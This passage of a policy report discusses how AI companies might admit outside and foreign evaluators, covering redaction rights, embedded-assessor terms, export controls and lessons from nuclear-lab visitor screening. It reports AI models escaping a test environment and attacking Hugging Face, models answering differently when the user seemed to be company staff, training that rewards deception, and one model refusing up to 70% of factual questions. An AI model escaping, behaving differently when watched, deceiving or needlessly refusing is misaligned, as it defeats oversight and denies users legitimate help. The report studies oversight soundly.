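Incident records may suit both sides best. They show guests what staff actually did when something went wrong, and a rival can make little use of a problem the company has since fixed. Guests would do best to pick the records at random from a numbered list of all incidents.

Documents cannot easily replace interviews. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none.

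Training procedures are the hardest item to open to examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. But an examiner may need the training information, because a company can accidentally teach a model to deceive by rewarding the wrong behaviour during training. A record of what the company rewarded would be good evidence of whether this had happened, and it would also help a competitor train its next model.

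Developers have shared unreleased models with outside testers for some time. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI gave testers secure access to early checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. But testers can't be sure that a model responds to them as it would to other users. Krywko reported that Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but testers working on the host company's computers might trigger it.

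### Data centres and weights

Visitors to a data centre can estimate how much computing the host could do there. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. The site then has about 50,000 chips. If each one performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the most the site can do in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, is

50,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^26 operations.

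This sets an upper limit on how much training the host could have done at that site in three months. Guests could roughly estimate the power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, so the tour mainly adds the type and number of chips, and it still doesn't show what the chips are computing.

A power meter might help show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Customer demand tends to follow the time of day. But an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or dummy calculations, and may have to do so to protect the electricity grid. Even a clear reading would not reveal what the model was learning. The building may also belong to a cloud company whose other customers have their own secrets.

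Guests don't need to take a model's weights away, and no host would let them. But they may reasonably want to know how well the host protects the weights, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of protection, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND's researchers thought reaching the highest level would take companies years of work and probably government help.

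An American company that wanted to reassure Chinese experts about the security of its model weights would have to describe its defences to people from a country they are meant to keep out. It could reveal less by naming the security level it aims for and having an auditor both sides trust report whether it reaches that level. Limits on how much data can leave the building, which Anthropic already uses, are also fairly safe to disclose, because a thief who knows the limit still has to get round it.

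### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse what had happened. Together they sent three people, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

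OpenAI set the scope and asked the outside examiners to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own investigation traced the trouble back to May and found that the company did not discover its role until 20 July. The examiners' week therefore covered the attack but left out most of the build-up and OpenAI's discovery of what its models had done. That week was the most useful for learning how the models behaved, but the weeks before and after would have been more useful for judging the company's management.

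The guests saw a lot within those limits. OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and provided about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work, including their raw step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. But the full data arrived only near the end of the investigation. The guests also could not question the main model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally, so they could not check whether it would do the same again. By contrast, after the UK institute's accident the same month, researchers recreated the situation and ran Mythos 5 through it.

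Time was short too. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, or less than seven minutes per transcript. They presumably did much of the work between visits, and they had help from AI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that their dependence on AI could weaken the investigation. OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the main tool for reading it. A rival's experts would probably insist on using their own model, and the host would then have to worry that the transcripts would end up on that model's servers.

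OpenAI did not pay the outside examiners, and it had the right to redact their report. They published the 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account. The arrangement was certainly more informative than a press release. METR thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent", though METR also had an interest in being invited back.

### From the September pledge to the first desks

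*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to go much further by giving outside evaluators desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings about risks, incidents and practices without editorial control from Anthropic, and say what access it had refused them. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

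Krywko reported that under Amodei's pledge Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thought that anyone who began with such a reservation had "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since some findings would help an attacker and must be removed. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, made the better objection that redactions would be political and commercial decisions rather than technical ones.

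Evaluators tried to set their own conditions. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. The signatories asked companies to give evaluators full editorial control, let them describe the access they received, and not make any payment depend on the findings. They also asked each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagreed.

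OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix a problem before anyone published it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It would also let outsiders assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that strangers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company ignores its own rules, because outsiders can't exploit that and the company may not fix it without publicity.

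The private negotiations were harder than the public promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The companies and evaluators were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source said the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

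Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR staff had started work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic kept no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). These terms came reasonably close to Amodei's promise. Three weeks later METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up development of new models. The report alarmed people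 in the field and prompted calls for regulation, so Anthropic's redaction right evidently did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome news.

### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

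The terms still fall well short of an employee's access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access the team asks for. Transluce may use raw reasoning from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models.

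Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards yet for such programmes, that the company expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

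| Guests and host | Time | What they examine | What the host can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days, summer 2026 | One week of the July incident | Material OpenAI redacts |
| METR at Anthropic | Since October | The company's risks and safeguards | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months from November | Whether models covertly resist control | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody confirms |
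| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information, and anything about internal-only models |

The newer arrangements at least give guests more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people. If they all work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the summer visitors.

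OpenAI still sets the limits on what each team can examine. METR, for example, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can decide what to look for in it. Similarly, military observers were allowed to question troops but not to choose the training ground.

### What a redaction right does to a report

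A redaction does the most damage when readers don't know about it. In the earlier example, guests who found 80% of real problems could raise their belief that the host was sound to 0.90 after a clean visit. If the host could secretly remove half of the problems they found, readers of the published report would learn about only 40% of real problems. A clean report should then raise their belief to just 0.76, even though the guests' inspection was equally thorough.

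Evaluators have therefore pushed for the right to describe what they could not do, which Apollo calls meta-transparency. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the cuts affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Readers of either report can at least see where the gaps are, which readers of the joint report from Wuhan could not.

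An outside reviewer can also check a company's redactions without publishing the withheld text. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model and judged the redactions against four criteria. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings and can also hear complaints about access. The committee is separate from the executives but part of the same organisation. WANO's confidential reviews of nuclear plants have a similar limitation, since outsiders have to trust that somebody inside will act on the findings.

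### Doubts about the guests

Axios reporter Curi (2026) noted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some friendly evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Others think evaluators are too close to the companies. Edwards called sharing an office "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because people find it hard to criticise colleagues they have come to like.

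Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, which Transluce plans to use in its report. He found that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argued that no such standard can stop a company from using future invitations as a reward. This may be the hardest problem while access is voluntary, since an evaluator that loses access loses much of its reason to exist. Goodfire is an example of how blurred the line between evaluator and company can get. OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to press reports that Mowshowitz cited, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

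An outside evaluator can also leak a company's secrets without meaning to. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believed they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that works with several leading companies is an attractive target, so each company's security depends partly on the evaluator's.

### Rivals that test each other

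As examiners, competitors resemble a foreign rival more closely than non-profits do, because they know what to look for and could benefit from what they find. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already public, but each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers.

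OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published criticism of them. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. Neither company entered the other's offices or saw its training methods, so the exercise exposed few secrets. It was still a useful check, because each company chose its own questions and wrote its own report.

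The exercise also survived a commercial dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. By contrast, the United States and China have usually cancelled military contacts when relations worsened, including safety meetings.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a draft contract for a second round of testing each other's models and came close to signing it, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, but they did not. If two San Francisco companies with similar safety teams and a successful first round could not agree on terms, a Chinese and an American company should expect slow progress, even on models already public.

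### Terms for a foreign state's experts

The largest difference between an American non-profit and a foreign government's experts is that a company can hold the non-profit to secrecy about what is left out of the report. METR's staff can read a sensitive passage, agree to its removal and keep quiet about it, and the company could sue them if they broke that agreement. Government experts would normally be expected to tell their superiors everything they learned, so redacting the report would keep secrets from the public but not from the experts' own government. An American company would also have little hope of enforcing a contract against the Chinese state.

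The host would therefore have to control what the guests saw, as at a nuclear site. That would rule out most of what makes the new arrangements valuable, including access to source code, training data and internal-only models. The risk of distillation would probably rule out access to raw reasoning too. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, presumably to keep assessors from going straight to a competitor, but there is no real equivalent for an expert who works for a government that supports its own AI companies. OpenAI also doesn't let even the assessors it chooses read its Slack, so it would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials read it.

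*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports coordination with China on AI safety, but as a separate step from embedded evaluators and together with strict export controls. It also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A company that holds this view might send its safety staff to meet Chinese researchers, but it is unlikely to let those researchers work inside the company as embedded evaluators.

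Some of the terms would still suit a foreign delegation. Guests could pay their own costs and agree in advance on a narrow subject and fixed dates. The host could approve each visitor, although a government, unlike a non-profit, might take a refusal as an insult. A good subject would be the one in Transluce's pilot, how well a company's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour. A host could discuss those tests and let the guests try some of them on a released model, without showing how it trained the next one.

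The summer investigation could be a model for a more urgent case, such as an American company's AI damaging Chinese computer systems, or the reverse. The victim's experts would have a strong claim to see the relevant records. Limiting them to one week of records would protect most of the host's secrets, but the victim's government would need to help choose the week, and the experts would need the data at the start. If the data arrived only near the end, the victim's officials would probably assume the host had spent the time removing records.

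The right to publish a list of refused requests may be the easiest term to copy, since a host can usually admit to withholding a document without revealing its contents. A rival government would also have fewer reasons than METR or Transluce to soften such a list, because its experts would not be hoping for jobs at the company and their institute would survive without another invitation.

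## Export controls on showing AI technology to foreigners

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. They can apply to a conversation in a San Francisco meeting room, so a company can break export law without shipping anything. Before a company invites a rival's experts, its lawyers have to work out which parts of the visit would need a licence.

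### When looking or talking is an export

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code (the text programmers write) to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version that a computer runs and that people find very hard to read.

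"Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Instructions for making a chip are technology in this sense, but the chip itself is not.

BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* describes two main ways to release technology or source code. A foreign person can inspect something that reveals it, or people can exchange it in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad. The word "reveals" matters most for a tour, because a visitor who walks past a rack of servers does not learn how to build one. The rule used to be stricter. A 2001 version, posted on cr.yp.to, counted any visual inspection of American equipment and facilities by foreign nationals. When BIS changed the definition in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

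Companies can, without a licence, show most Chinese guests most technology that is not on BIS's list of controlled technologies. The main exceptions concern military uses and organisations on BIS's Entity List. These organisations need a licence to receive anything the regulations cover. BIS added Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List in 2025, so a guest who represents either one may need a licence to see things that other Chinese guests could see freely.

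The guest's nationality also matters. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt from the deemed export rule, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. For everyone else, BIS looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* explains that the separate rules for military technology include every country where a person has held citizenship, so the same engineer would also count as Chinese. Even if the guest is an American permanent resident, a host that knows the guest will carry controlled technology to Beijing could be taking part in an ordinary export.

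The regulations do not cover published information, so a host can talk to anyone about a public research paper or a model with published weights. They also exempt research if the scientists intend to publish the results and have agreed to no restrictions on them. But an engineer who answers a guest's question by describing other unpublished experiments goes beyond these exemptions, even if every slide in the presentation was public.

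### The short-lived control on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example could perform that many in about 23 days. The rule exempted published weights and those of closed models less powerful than the best open one.

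The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS does not currently enforce a general control on the most advanced model weights.

Weights are still the part of a model that fits export law best. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. But no general control covers weights, so Commerce has to act against one company at a time to keep them from reaching foreigners. In June 2026 it applied that power to whole models and to people who would never see the weights.

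### The order of June 2026

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

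The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

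Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet is an export. The government has two plausible arguments that it is. A rival might train its own model on the answers (distillation), which would make access almost as valuable as the technology itself. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology themselves.

The arguments on the other side seem stronger. Users never see the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if they already covered it. Harvard Law Review adds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes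 reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not all count as releases just because someone might be able to copy the model from them.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, before any court had settled the question. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had asked whether the department had followed the required interagency process. The head of BIS later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

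Commerce loosened the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to DW.

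The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the same work would have needed a licence under the letter's terms. A foreign institute can therefore lose its access overnight even if the company wants the testing to continue. A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

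In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Anthropic has not confirmed why. The June order may have made it more cautious, but the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, so American companies had not generally stopped working with foreign testers. A Chinese government institute would find it much harder to get a licence than a British one, because Lutnick named Chinese military intelligence as one of the dangers.

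### China's catalogue and the October draft

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue that sorts technologies into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones and only have to register their contracts for the rest, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The catalogue already covered some AI. In 2020 the ministries added technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok.

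On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. They invited comments until 15 November. The full announcement is *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM). PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that the proposal came as the two governments were making progress in their talks on AI safety.

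The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write and vary malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure or national defence. Companies would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), they would also need one for models with more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). This limit is easy to check but a poor measure of ability, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable by training it for longer.

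Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. Companies that wanted to publish a restricted model, do joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards could get a licence almost automatically.

A ministry spokesperson told reporters that the main test was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as exporting it, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not. The Chinese draft is therefore clear on the question that American lawyers dispute.

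Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must judge for themselves whether it applies. It covers selling a technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, transferring control of its owner to a foreign party and any other case the ministry specifies. The list does not mention laboratory tours. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by an account affiliated with state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October.

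A tour could still fall under separate Chinese rules for items with both civilian and military uses. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) also applies export controls when Chinese citizens or companies provide controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals, similar to the American rule on deemed exports. A careful Chinese host would therefore check both sets of rules.

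### One day at an AI company, in each direction

Suppose a Chinese safety researcher spends a day at an American AI company. The researcher is not an American resident and does not work for an organisation on the Entity List. The table shows where the visit might require a licence, and what would change if an American researcher visited a Chinese company after the October draft took effect.

| Part of the day | Chinese guest in the United States | American guest in China |
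|---|---|---|
| Safety briefing | Only if staff go beyond published material | Only if staff explain unpublished, listed technology |
| Test results | Not for scores; possibly for full answers | Not for scores; possibly for hacking methods |
| Live query session | Disputed; yes if a Commerce letter covers the model | Probably not |
| Training code | Yes, though the company may not need a licence | Yes, if it is unpublished and listed |
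| Computing cluster | Not for looking; possibly for explanations | Not for looking; possibly for explanations |

Guests' questions make the briefing the hardest part to keep within export-control limits, although it is the easiest to plan. A company could agree on the subjects beforehand and have a lawyer in the room, but this would make the engineers less forthcoming.

A table of scores shows how well a model performed without revealing how it was built. Sharing the model's full answers is riskier, because BIS controls some information about hacking tools and dangerous pathogens, and a model without safeguards might include such information in its answers. The raw records a guest most needs to check a score are therefore also the most likely to need a licence.

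The query session needs no licence under the traditional view, because the guest sees only answers. The June order rests on a different view, that giving a foreigner access to the model is itself an export. Under that view, a demonstration would carry somewhat less legal risk than a hosted evaluation, because the guest would never operate the model.

Letting a guest read training code is the clearest case of a release, because the guest has inspected source code. The company would then have to find out how BIS classifies the code. BIS has no general control on code for training language models, so the company might well not need a licence, but few companies would want to guess. Glimpsing a screen from across the room is probably not a release, though photographing it could be.

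The cluster may contain chips that the company could not sell to China without a licence, but letting a Chinese visitor see them does not export them. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* advises staff that a foreigner in the United States can even operate controlled equipment without a licence, although explaining the technology behind it may require one. The company might therefore need a licence for an engineer to tell the visitor how it links thousands of chips.

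In China, the query session would be easier for the American guest. If foreigners can use a restricted model from abroad without it counting as an export, a supervised session in Beijing should not count as one either. Hacking tests would be harder because, although the guest could presumably read the model's answers, the host could not get a licence to explain a prohibited technique for generating malicious code.

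An American visiting Beijing could also break American law, because the rule on spoken exchanges applies abroad. Explaining how an American institute brings out a model's hidden abilities might release technology to the Chinese hosts. Test questions about weapons might contain controlled information. If they do, carrying them to China on a laptop would be an export.

### Ways to hold the visit lawfully

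The most direct solution is to apply for a licence. The company describes the technology and names the people who will receive it, and the government decides, which can take months. The two sides have to settle the programme in advance, but guests learn more if they choose what to inspect on the day. A licence for a whole class of records, such as every incident report from the past year, would let guests pick their own sample. Officials might find such a broad request harder to approve.

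Using only published material avoids most of the delay. The host could publish its testing procedure, then go through it with the guests, who could try it on a model with public weights. However, the guests would learn almost nothing about the host's unreleased models, and the host's staff would still have to be careful about what they said.

A visit sponsored by both governments could remove more of the uncertainty. Commerce's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, and the department could presumably write a similar letter for a named delegation on fixed dates. China's commerce ministry could confirm in advance that the programme did not require registration. But sponsorship alone would not exempt the company, and either government could withdraw its permission the night before a visit. Official guests would also be more likely to prompt the military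 and intelligence concerns behind the June order.

A meeting in a third country would help with visas and politics but not much with export law. American staff who explain controlled technology to a Chinese expert in Singapore are still exporting it. Moving a model to a neutral computer there would be even harder. An American company would be sending its weights abroad, and a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on foreign servers. The Chinese draft offers nearly automatic licences for models on a company's own foreign cloud, but a computer the company controlled would not be neutral.

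The model weights could stay in their home countries while experts from both countries met in Singapore and queried the models over the internet. The Chinese draft would allow this for Chinese models. For American models, the company would need the Commerce Department to confirm that it does not regard the session as an export, at least until Congress or a court settles the question.

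## Screening foreign visitors: the US national laboratories

A foreign intelligence service can exploit a visit that complies with export law, so the host has to decide whom to admit and how closely to watch them. Three American laboratories that design nuclear weapons have had to make these decisions thousands of times a year: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The US Department of Energy owns all three and sets the rules for visitors, which Congress has tightened after each major security scare.

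### Why weapons laboratories have foreign guests

Much of the work at these laboratories is unclassified. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) put the share at perhaps 70 to 75%. The department's laboratories did only 1 or 2% of the world's research and development, so their scientists had to keep up with research elsewhere. This became more important after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, because weapons scientists then had to rely on computer models, which draw on open research in materials, lasers and computing.

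The laboratories also needed recruits. A group of senior scientists at Los Alamos described an advertisement for a research post in nuclear materials that drew 24 applicants, none of them American citizens (Wilhelmy 1999, *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

Some visits directly served American security. Staff from the laboratories were helping Russia guard its plutonium and enriched uranium, which required travelling there and hosting Russian specialists in return. The National Academies warned that if the United States closed its weapons laboratories even to controlled visits, other countries would probably close theirs to Americans.

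### From request to debriefing

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the 1990s screening procedure in *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997). The rules distinguished visits of up to 30 days from assignments, which could last two years. A request went through roughly these steps.

1. A laboratory employee agreed to act as host and stated who was coming and what they would discuss.
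2. If the visitor came from a country on the department's sensitive list, such as China, Russia, India or Israel, the department could ask agencies including the CIA and FBI to search their files. This background check was compulsory for assignments but usually optional for short visits.
3. If the subject was sensitive, department officials had to approve the visit, even for a guest from a friendly country.
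4. The laboratory issued a badge and limited the visitor to certain zones. Most foreigners worked in "controlled areas", which held no classified work but could contain commercially or militarily useful information. Only 5 to 10% entered classified areas, always with an escort.
5. Counterintelligence officers briefed some of the hosts beforehand and questioned them afterwards.

The department rarely refused a visitor because of a bad background check. More often it shortened the visit, assigned a stricter escort, or limited the subjects discussed and the buildings visited. This was sensible, because the files used in such checks are incomplete and often wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 visitors work for an intelligence service, and the agencies have files on five of them. If the checks flag those five and 35 harmless scientists, refusing all 40 would halve the number of agents who got in, but would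 turn away seven harmless scientists for each agent stopped.

### What the auditors found

In practice, the laboratories skipped many of these steps. GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988) covered 21 months in 1986 and 1987, when about 6,700 foreigners visited. The auditors examined the files of 818 visitors from communist and other sensitive countries. Department rules required checks on 253 of them, but the department had results for only 20 before they arrived. It also let in three suspected foreign agents.

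The laboratories also overlooked visits that involved sensitive subjects. The department had identified one such visit among the 818, and the auditors found at least 37 more. Hosts had submitted only about a quarter of the reports required after visits, so the department often didn't know what visitors had learned.

The number of visitors then grew by more than half, and in 1994 the department let Los Alamos and Sandia skip most checks to save money and clear a backlog. Livermore did not ask for the exemption, so GAO's 1997 audit allows a rough comparison of the two policies.

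| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries, 1994–96 | Share checked | Share of Chinese visitors checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 1,602 | 44% | 39% |
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 5% | 2% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 5% | 1% |

Government Executive (1997) reported that the department checked 199 of the 1,464 Chinese visitors to the three laboratories. The auditors found 13 cases, all at Los Alamos or Sandia, in which people with suspected intelligence connections got in without a check. They could not confirm that any of these visits had compromised American security.

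About 4% of the checks the department obtained turned up damaging information. If the 4,580 unchecked visits were similar, checking them would have turned up about 180 more cases. The real number may be lower, since the laboratories probably checked the visitors who worried them most.

Staff were often careless once visitors were inside. At one laboratory, six boxes marked as sensitive stood in a hallway open to foreign visitors. A newsletter containing classified information went to 11 foreigners. An employee saw security staff posing as thieves carry a whole computer out of a building and didn't challenge them. After being told to limit the hours of guests from sensitive countries, one host moved the guests and the research to a site outside the laboratory.

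The counterintelligence staff was too small to watch every visitor. In 1996 Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 people doing this work for about 2,800 foreign visits, or about 11 each working day. The Energy Department accepted GAO's recommendations but thought GAO overstated the value of background checks.

### The Cox report and Wen Ho Lee

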